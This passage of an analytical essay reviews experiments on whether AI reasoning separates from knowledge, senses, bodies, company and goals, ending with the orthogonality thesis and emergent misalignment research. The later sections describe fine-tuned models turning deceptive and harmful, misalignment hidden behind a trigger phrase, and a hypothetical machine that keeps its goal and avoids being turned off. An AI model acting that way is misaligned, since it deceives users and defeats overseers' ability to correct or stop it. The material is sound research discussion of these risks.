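| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows about factual questions make the most useful comparison, because they can involve the same questions. The edited model could still find and use an answer in a passage, but it was worse at answering from memory. Its accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming the heads of companies but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities.

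Arithmetic is harder to classify as reasoning or knowledge. One word problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities that have 20, 80 and 160. The edited model worked out these three numbers with exactly the same steps as the original, but added them up to 220, while the original got 260. It had kept the ability to plan the solution but lost some of its ability to calculate, so even a simple word problem seems to use at least two mechanisms.

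Neurologists would call this a dissociation in one direction only. Arithmetic and recall need exact answers, so any damage to these layers might affect them first. Ruling that out would require an edit that destroys logical reasoning but leaves memory for facts intact, the equivalent of the patient who recognises faces but not tools. Merullo and colleagues also admit that the components they removed might have contained precise machinery for arithmetic rather than memorised sums. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text by about 20%.

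Still, the model recites almost nothing and reasons about as well as before, which is decent evidence that recitation and reasoning rely on partly separate mechanisms. This is not evidence about whether reasoning can be learned separately from knowledge, because the model learned its logic and its facts from the same text. It also kept its command of language and most of its facts, so nobody has seen how it would reason without them.

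### Practice in mathematics

A third test resembles the trials of working-memory training. Researchers train a model intensively in one subject and look for gains in others. Mathematics is convenient for this training because a program can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with a model called Qwen3-14B-Base, which had 14 billion weights, and a set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation, from correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward only for the right final answer. The problems were the same in both cases, and these are some of the scores:

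| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

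Both copies became much better at mathematics. The one that learned by imitation became worse at programming and following instructions, while the one that learned by reinforcement improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 models that other developers had trained.

Their partial explanation is that reinforcement changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did. Under reinforcement, the words whose probabilities changed most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

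Some of these gains look too large to come from better reasoning, so they may not show the broad transfer that working-memory training failed to produce in people. The planning score rose from about 11 to well over 60 whichever method the researchers used. A model that has only learned to predict text often fails to answer in the required form, or keeps writing after it has answered. Any practice that rewards a clear final answer could fix this and so raise scores on tests that have little to do with mathematics.

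### Why the same practice can help one model and harm another

Results from October 2026 make it look less likely that reinforcement learning improves reasoning in general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming, but not at everything.

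If practice in mathematics strengthened a single capacity, it should have helped both models in much the same areas. Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that reinforcement mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. To check this, they compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. Another language model grouped the solutions by strategy, such as trying every possibility or deriving a formula. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy in all 16 attempts.

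In their mathematical model, a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes its preferences on a new problem according to how much that problem resembles the ones it practised:

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

π₀(z | x′) is the probability that the original model picks strategy z on the new problem x′, and π_t is the probability after training. The x_i are the training problems, and c measures how much the new problem overlaps with each of them.

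For example, suppose practice on one training problem raises the model's use of algebra from 50% to 90% and cuts trial and error from 50% to 10%. This multiplies the probability of algebra by 1.8 and the probability of trial and error by 0.2. On a new problem, the original model used algebra 30% of the time and trial and error 70%. If the overlap is 1, the same factors give 0.54 for algebra and 0.14 for trial and error, so the trained model uses algebra 0.54/(0.54 + 0.14), or 79%, of the time. If the overlap is 0.5, it uses algebra 56% of the time.

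Whether this is an improvement depends on the new problem. The chance of picking a strategy that works rises from 30% to 79% if only algebra works there, but falls from 70% to 21% if only trial and error works. The same training could therefore have opposite effects on two models that tend to use different strategies or that treat different problems as alike.

The account also explains why training often raises a model's score on a first attempt but lowers the proportion of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model stops using rare strategies that occasionally worked. But the proportion solved within 1,024 attempts can also rise when a rare strategy is the right one. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on a first attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

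It is unclear whether reinforcement learning ever teaches a model a new strategy. In 12.7% of the trained model's solutions, the strategy had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 attempts are too few to reveal every strategy the original model uses. A strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. The mathematical model can't be used to answer the question either, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start.

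At least part of the difference between the two models also has a simpler explanation. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-14B-Base had not. If some of Qwen's gains came from learning to give a clear answer, Gemma had less room to improve in that way. The comparison of strategies covered only Qwen, so it doesn't show that Gemma's losses came from a change of strategy.

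If either explanation is right, the models transferred particular habits, just as the children in Chan, Mueller and Masson's experiment carried ways of remembering things over to an unfamiliar task.

### Networks that learn only puzzles

All the models so far, except some of Jiang and colleagues' networks, learned from human writing at some stage. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described the Tiny Recursive Model, which learns from none. It has about 7 million weights, a thousandth as many as the model that Merullo and colleagues edited. It drafts an answer to a puzzle and repeatedly revises it, using the same few layers each time. After training on about a thousand Sudoku puzzles and rearranged copies of them, it solved 87% of a set of very hard ones. It also solved about 45% of the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, more than several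 far larger language models of the time, and about 8% of the harder second version.

This shows that a system can learn to solve some demanding puzzles without language, a body or social interaction. But each kind of puzzle needed its own training, so the network trained on Sudoku can't solve mazes. For ARC-AGI, the training included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, and a new puzzle would require more training. The network only turns one grid into another, so it can't follow a written instruction, answer a question about its solution or use a fact that isn't in the puzzle. Like Deep Blue, it can work without a body, a society or a wider environment partly because it does so little.

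Researchers have so far had to add human text to give models wider abilities. Jiang and colleagues got their best result with web text by keeping only the feed-forward layers from the first stage of training, but the model still needed 42% of the usual text. Lee and colleagues trained their models on at least 4 billion tokens of human-written material after the grids. Human writing also influenced which procedural data they used. Jiang and colleagues trained their larger models on removing repeats, merging lists and sorting because these tasks had worked best for predicting human text and code. Lee and colleagues found that the best grids were roughly as complex as the human-written material that followed.

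Lee and colleagues hope to reverse the proportions of synthetic data and text, so that a model learns mostly from synthetic data and then learns what words mean from a small, carefully chosen body of text. It isn't clear that their grids could support this, because more grid data eventually stopped helping when cells had ten or fifteen possible states, though with two states the benefit kept growing. If the plan worked, it would be much stronger evidence that reasoning can be acquired separately from human knowledge, but the model would still depend on people for the meanings of its words.

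## Experiments that give AI models senses, bodies or company

Researchers can add what critics say a model lacks, instead of taking human material away from it. Training on photographs will naturally make a model better at describing photographs. If the interdependence critique is right about machines, it should also make the model better at tasks unrelated to pictures, such as following a legal argument. To test for such transfer, researchers need to compare the model with a control, a second copy that had equal training without the addition.

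### Senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. One covers seven properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The other covers how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for action with the torso.

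The researchers tested four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini from text and images. The models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly people experience each thing.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so for each property, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of properties on which each model met this standard.

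| Kind of property | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models learned some things very well from text alone. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant things are correlated with the average human ratings at 0.90. But three of the four models did not reach the human standard on anything that involved a sense or a movement.

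To see what images had contributed, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 and Gemini improved most on properties that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easily people can imagine a thing. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have spread beyond vision, though not far, since people often see the things they touch.

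Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this use of language models as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't separate them cleanly, because GPT-4 was newer and probably differed in much more than images. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. On taste, for example, GPT-3.5 agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations. GPT-4 closed almost all of that gap, but images seem unlikely to explain the improvement, because taste has practically no link to vision in people's ratings.

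Another experiment improved a model's ratings without giving it any senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to different senses and body parts. They then used a separate set of 1,572 words to test how closely the model matched people in which words it treated as similar. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before the training, the model rated "shouter" about equally for every sense and body part. Afterwards, its ratings peaked for hearing and the mouth, as people's do.

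GPT-4o-mini can process images, but its original ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08). So training on images doesn't guarantee human-like judgements about what people see, and a few thousand ratings in text can supply many of those judgements. A critic could fairly reply that the ratings came from people who can see and touch.

Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's ratings of English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. However, a copy that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less at giving ratings, and it did no better than the original on five of the eleven properties. A person who had just learned what shouting feels like could use that knowledge both to answer questions and to give ratings.

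Ratings may also overstate how much models use what they have learned. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list a concept's properties in their own words, and found that 21 language models consistently ground abstract concepts very differently from people. It also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life, so a model can evidently contain such information without using it as people do.

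All these experiments measure how closely models resemble people, not how intelligent they are. A model that misjudges how much the torso is involved in experiencing a flower may still plan a journey well. Testing the critique's prediction would require training two models that differ only in whether their training includes images, then comparing them on problems that have nothing to do with sight.

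### Bodies

The models in Xu and colleagues' study did especially badly on movement, as one would expect if some things can be learned from having a body but not from text. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, which would leave models little to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. Wu and colleagues' results slightly favour the first explanation, because their model's ratings for movement improved without any experience of moving.

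Robots could provide such experience. Xu and colleagues look forward to models connected to sensors and robots, and mention RT-2, a Google model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. RT-2 began as a model of images and text, and its designers wanted that earlier learning to help the robot. Success of this kind shows that learning transfers from language and vision to movement. If the critique is right, learning should transfer in the other direction, and hours of picking up cups would improve a model's answers to questions about something else. One could test this by training one copy of a model on robot recordings and another on the same amount of extra text or video, then giving both a written test.

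Yann LeCun argues that text alone will not produce human-level AI. He wants machines to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, largely by watching video. One argument for this is that learning about the physical world from language is inefficient, even if it is possible with enough text. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion from an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, while a child learns about flowers from a few walks and conversations. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently the child learns, since she also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

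Even if LeCun is right, video provides sight without action. A model that only watches is like the kittens that rode in Held and Hein's carriage. Better results from video would support the view that intelligence needs perception, but they wouldn't show that it needs a body.

### Conversations inside one model

Experiments on company have come closest to testing the critique's prediction. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained to reason step by step do better because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. They compared what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote before answering 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects with what ordinary models built from the same or closely related starting points wrote.

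Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in the working: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions repeatedly, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective repeatedly. These figures are adjusted for its longer working. DeepSeek-R1 also used these behaviours more on harder problems. In one case, when rewriting a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, it proposed a phrase, objected that the phrase added a new idea, and tried another.

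Gemini also identified separate "perspectives" in the working and described the personality and expertise of each. According to *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a LessWrong post that examines the study in detail, the reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives and the others about 1.4. Kim and colleagues checked the method on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. With two speakers, Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person. This shows that Gemini can tell people apart when several are present, but it doesn't rule out the error that matters here, which is counting one person who changes his mind several times as several people.

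To find out whether conversation causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of simpler features. One feature, number 30939, is active on words such as "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise, and about two-thirds of its appearances are in conversations. At every token the model wrote, they added a multiple of this feature to its activity:

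$$h'_t = h_t + s\, d$$

Here h_t is the activity at token t, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength of the change. The model then played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Strength of the surprise feature | Share of 1,024 problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| −10 | 23.8% |
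| 0 (no change) | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Strengthening one feature doubled the model's accuracy, a gain of 28 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also strengthened features chosen at random, and those associated with conversation improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than the others. If an association with conversation generally adds about 4 points, most of the 28-point gain must come from something more specific to this feature. The feature may lead the model to detect failed attempts, since strengthening it made the model check results against the target almost six more times per problem.

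### What reinforcement learning rewards

Kim and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown. They based 90% of the reward on correct answers and the rest on correct format, and did not reward conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common throughout training. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. By step 120, the model was using "we" and writing that it had again had no luck.

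In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave some copies of the model 500 worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning. The solutions were either dialogues among two to four invented characters or monologues. Both kinds covered the same problems and reached correct answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size from Meta.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after monologues | Accuracy after dialogues |
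| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, step 40 | 28% | 38% |
| Llama, step 70 | 5% | 11% |
| Llama, step 150 | 18% | 40% |

Dialogues gave both models a faster start. However, *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the two versions of Qwen ended up almost equally accurate, while the two versions of Llama did not.

One result directly concerns the critique's prediction, because it shows transfer well beyond the training domain. Models that had imitated dialogues about Countdown then learned to tell true political headlines from false ones, a task with no arithmetic in it, faster than models that had imitated nothing. They were not compared with models that had imitated monologues, so the benefit could have come from practice at working through a problem and giving an answer in the required form, with or without invented characters.

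### Company or a way of searching?

An earlier experiment used the same game and the same two small models but no dialogue. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score to about 60% but Llama's only to about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did.

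They then gave Llama examples of these habits to imitate before reinforcement learning:

- After examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
- After examples with the same habits but wrong answers, it did just as well.
- After examples with the reasoning left out or replaced by filler, it stayed at about 30 to 35%.

So a single voice that checks its work and abandons approaches that fail can produce the improvement. This also suggests a problem with the comparison between dialogues and monologues. In Kim and colleagues' sample dialogue, the characters get 20, remember that they need 32, and recalculate. The speaker in the sample monologue gets the right answer the first time and confirms it. If the other examples are similar, only the dialogues taught Llama to recover from mistakes. A fairer control would be monologues with as many false starts as the dialogues.

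Kim and colleagues argue that conversation does more than encourage habits such as checking and backtracking. In their statistical analysis, these habits accounted for only about a fifth of the gain from the surprise feature. But the analysis relies on Gemini's counts, so any useful searching that Gemini failed to count would look like a direct benefit of conversation.

The evidence from other models is also mixed. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, in the internal activity of four models. The strength of these roles during a solution helped predict whether the answer would be right, but not clearly better than random directions in the network's activity did. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the most predictive roles at particular points in the solution, accuracy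 rose by 1 to 4 percentage points in three models and fell from 53% to 38.5% in the fourth. One would expect more consistent results if reasoning depended on inner characters, although these eight roles are stages of problem solving rather than personalities.

A conversation does not automatically help, either. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), models did worse when a problem came up during a dialogue than when they received it alone. On one task, the score of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights fell from 0.91 to 0.25. Telling the model that it had a role in a dialogue, without including the dialogue itself, lowered the score only to 0.87. The other speaker in these dialogues makes requests that the model must keep track of, rather than offering criticism as in the conversations Kim and colleagues describe.

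Some researchers still consider reasoning fundamentally social. *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning* (2026) argues that intelligence begins as dialogue with others and becomes reasoning when the learner internalises it. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), which builds on theories like Mercier and Sperber's, holds that people start from an intuition, find reasons for it, and improve those reasons when others object. Reinforcement learning may have produced inner dialogue in models because arguing is a good way to find errors, or simply because the training text was full of dialogue, just as someone who learned arithmetic in French may go on counting in French.

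Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The difference between simulated and real company matters more for separability. A real colleague may know something I don't, or want something different, and can refuse to be persuaded. Characters generated by one set of weights can bring out what the model already contains, but they can't add a fact that it lacks. Their success suggests that a system working alone can use some habits that people practise in company, which supports separability in operation but leaves open where those habits came from.

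Separate models that play or argue with one another are a little closer to real company. In a game such as Go, a copy of the same program is a useful opponent because it is always equally strong, but it has no knowledge that the player lacks. *Social Reasoning in Machines* suggests that a large enough group of ordinary agents could match a single agent with perfect knowledge. Some of the group's advantage would come simply from making more attempts. If one attempt at a Countdown problem succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and anyone can check which one is right. To show that talking helps, a team of five models has to beat one model given five attempts.

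### What the text already contains

Every model in these experiments had already learned from human writing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that such text contains the results of human grounding, through the senses and social life, and that a model exploits this grounding "without possessing it". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups the models with libraries, newspapers and internet search, as ways for people to use what others have found out. People also contribute after the main training by rating a model's answers, partly from experience that nobody wrote down.

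This weakens the usual argument for separability. If a model without a body reasons well, it doesn't follow that reasoning could have arisen without bodies. The model may be like someone who finds her way through an unfamiliar city with a map made by people who probably walked its streets.

It also weakens the usual arguments against separability. If adding images or robot data doesn't improve a model's reasoning, a critic can say that the model had already learned from text most of what senses and bodies teach. But the critic then has to accept that a system can get those benefits second-hand, without a body of its own. If the additions do help, a defender of separability can point to Wu and colleagues' result and ask whether the right text would have helped as much.

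Human bodies and societies are a cause of a model's abilities, because the model learns from text that people wrote, but they are not a component of those abilities. It is hard to test whether anything else could have had the same effect, because the systems that have learned without human text, such as the networks that solve Sudoku, have so far been too narrow for a conclusive test.

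## Whether ability can be trained apart from goals

Human writing contains people's aims and values as well as their knowledge, so a model trained on it may pick up all three. If it does, ability and goals may be harder to separate in practice than in theory. Philosophers who discuss the question mostly ask which minds are possible. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models in one narrow skill and checked whether their behavior changed on other tasks.

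### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant machine could therefore have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on one island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

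Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that people are a poor guide to what other minds might want. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. He also draws on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, knowledge alone could not give a machine a goal. Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if beliefs could produce motives, a strong enough desire could override them.

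Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* offers a more concrete argument. Suppose aliens promised people a fortune for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it helped. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce, so it could be at least as good at making them as the people were.

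This is persuasive about what an intelligent system can do once it exists. But the people in the example learned science and common sense while they wanted many other things, such as friends and answers to their questions, so the example doesn't show that a mind could have become intelligent while wanting only paperclips.

The thesis also depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be highly intelligent, because he could plan faultlessly for the days he cares about. Someone who thinks intelligence includes having sensible aims will disagree, but Yudkowsky points out that a machine would be just as powerful if we refused to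 call it intelligent.

### Possible, buildable or likely

It is possible to speak fluent Italian and know nothing about Italy. A determined teacher could probably produce such a speaker with carefully chosen textbooks. But ordinary students learn a good deal about Italy along with the language. The orthogonality thesis has three similar versions:

- A highly intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible.
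- People could actually build such a mind.
- The usual ways of training AI leave goals and ability independent, so that developers can improve one without changing the other.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He says in a footnote that this doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, likewise makes claims only about which agents can exist. Yudkowsky says that the thesis concerns the whole range of possible designs, and that some designs suit some goals better than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from the thesis only that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

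People often read too much into the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the leap from saying that hostile AI is possible to saying that it is likely, or even almost certain. In the essay's poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 readers chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, and the wording clearly affected the answers, but the confusion is easy to understand because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated".

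The essay also suggests ways goals and ability might be correlated in practice. Most developers want AI with goals people can live with, and may manage to build it. Or a machine might have to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. Either would make a brilliant paperclip maker less likely, though still possible.

Mitchell objects that Bostrom's paperclip machine seems to lack basic common sense while keeping a computer's speed and precision. But the machine needn't lack common sense, since it could understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips and make them anyway. Mitchell also argues more broadly that human intelligence is closely tied to emotion. Evidence from Damasio's patients gives this some support, but evidence about people can't rule out other kinds of mind.

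Her objection is stronger against the other two versions. If a machine can get common sense only by learning from people, it may also acquire some of their desires and biases. Bostrom similarly allows that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Language models make this look less certain, because they can learn a good deal about human values from text without anyone programming them in.

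### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis under one interpretation but deny that it supports the conclusion people usually draw from it. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
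3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction.

They argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. An argument that switches meanings in this way is invalid.

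Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to do what people do, including think about its goals and sometimes change them. It is then no longer obvious that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is explaining how the machine becomes dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than people, but they consider only moves on the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

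The best reply comes from Häggström (2021), who argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A program that considers the risk of being turned off is considering more means to the same end. It could also consider changing that end, but it would have to compare goals by its current goal, the only standard it has. For example, a machine built to make paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the machine would keep its original goal.

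He describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and all its paperclips unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine would then agree to change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon's own illustration fits this reply. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general's broader view changes her plans but gives her no reason to question her aim of winning the war.

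Häggström's reply answers the charge that the argument has to use two meanings of intelligence. It is less successful at showing that a machine would keep its goal, because he assumes the machine has a single, stable final goal to begin with. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems mattered more, Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind this way had never had paperclips as its final goal. He later admits this answer is somewhat circular.

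He also concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Bostrom's definition allows another reply, since an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral truths.

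Häggström also describes a middle position, suggested by Armstrong. Agents that reflected on their goals might end up with one of a limited number of possible goals, depending on where they started. Goals would then be neither fully independent of intelligence nor tied to a single correct morality.

### Values learned from text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) raises a different objection, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. Like the enactivists, Heylighen starts from the way living things maintain themselves, and he traces their values to it. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is following a preference that evolved because bitter berries are often poisonous. A language model doesn't maintain itself and gets its goals from its users' requests, so Heylighen sees no reason for it to seek power or survival. But it absorbs human values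 along with human knowledge from text, and those values help it focus on what is relevant.

He adds that an intelligence without such values would face the frame problem, because no computer could calculate how good or bad every possible consequence would be. Dreyfus also raised this problem.

This is a good reason to think that an intelligent system needs some preferences, but not that it needs human ones. A desire for paperclips also makes some things relevant, such as the price of steel. And a system can pursue a goal without calculating every consequence, as companies do when they pursue profit.

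Heylighen's account of where models get their values is more convincing. But people's writing records their cruelty and dishonesty as well as their kindness, so a model trained on it learns about all three. Its later training may affect which of these influence its behaviour.

### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues published the founding experiment on this question in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models that already behaved well, meaning they trained them further on a specialised set of examples. In these examples, an assistant responded with code containing security flaws. Such a flaw might let a stranger read a shop's customer records.

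Language models trained to write insecure code also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways when asked general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Betley's team ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code can't explain it. Models trained on the original insecure code, but with the user requesting it for teaching, did not show the effect either, so the flaws alone can't explain it. The difference was in what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who supplies flawed code for a class is helping, but someone who gives it to a customer without telling them is probably dishonest in other ways too.

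*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Training on insecure code increased misalignment on all six tests. The increase was 23 percentage points on a test of deception, 20 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether answers are true), and 13 on the paper's own test of alignment. These increases are large, but they look more like a tendency that affects some answers than a complete change of character.

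The same work tried models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, and trained each model twice with different random settings. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which reviews the replications, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned both times, and the effect was concentrated in the largest ones. So training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment in some models, but not reliably.

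Models that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more, even after accounting for model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that their good behaviour may depend heavily on a single pattern of internal activity, so disrupting it has wide effects. A simpler explanation could be that models with poor scores at the start had less room to get worse.

### The teaching control under a different prompt

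Later tests showed that the models trained on the teaching examples were less harmless than they had seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) asked versions of GPT-4.1 general questions, both alone and inside text that resembled the requests in the teaching examples.

| What GPT-4.1 learned from | Misalignment on plain questions | Misalignment when the question resembled a teaching request |
| --- | --- | --- |
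| Secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code for teaching | Near zero | Higher on some questions |
| Insecure code without that explanation | High | High |

GPT-4o behaved differently. After learning from the teaching examples, it stayed close to zero on most questions even when they resembled those examples.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a similar effect with a much shorter cue. When researchers began prompts with the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none after the same sentence, so the sentence alone wasn't the cause. The sentence also doesn't mention bad behavior, so the models probably weren't just following instructions.

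The explanation that came with the code therefore prevented most of the spread, but in some models part of the misalignment remained, and a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have missed it.

### When cheating spreads

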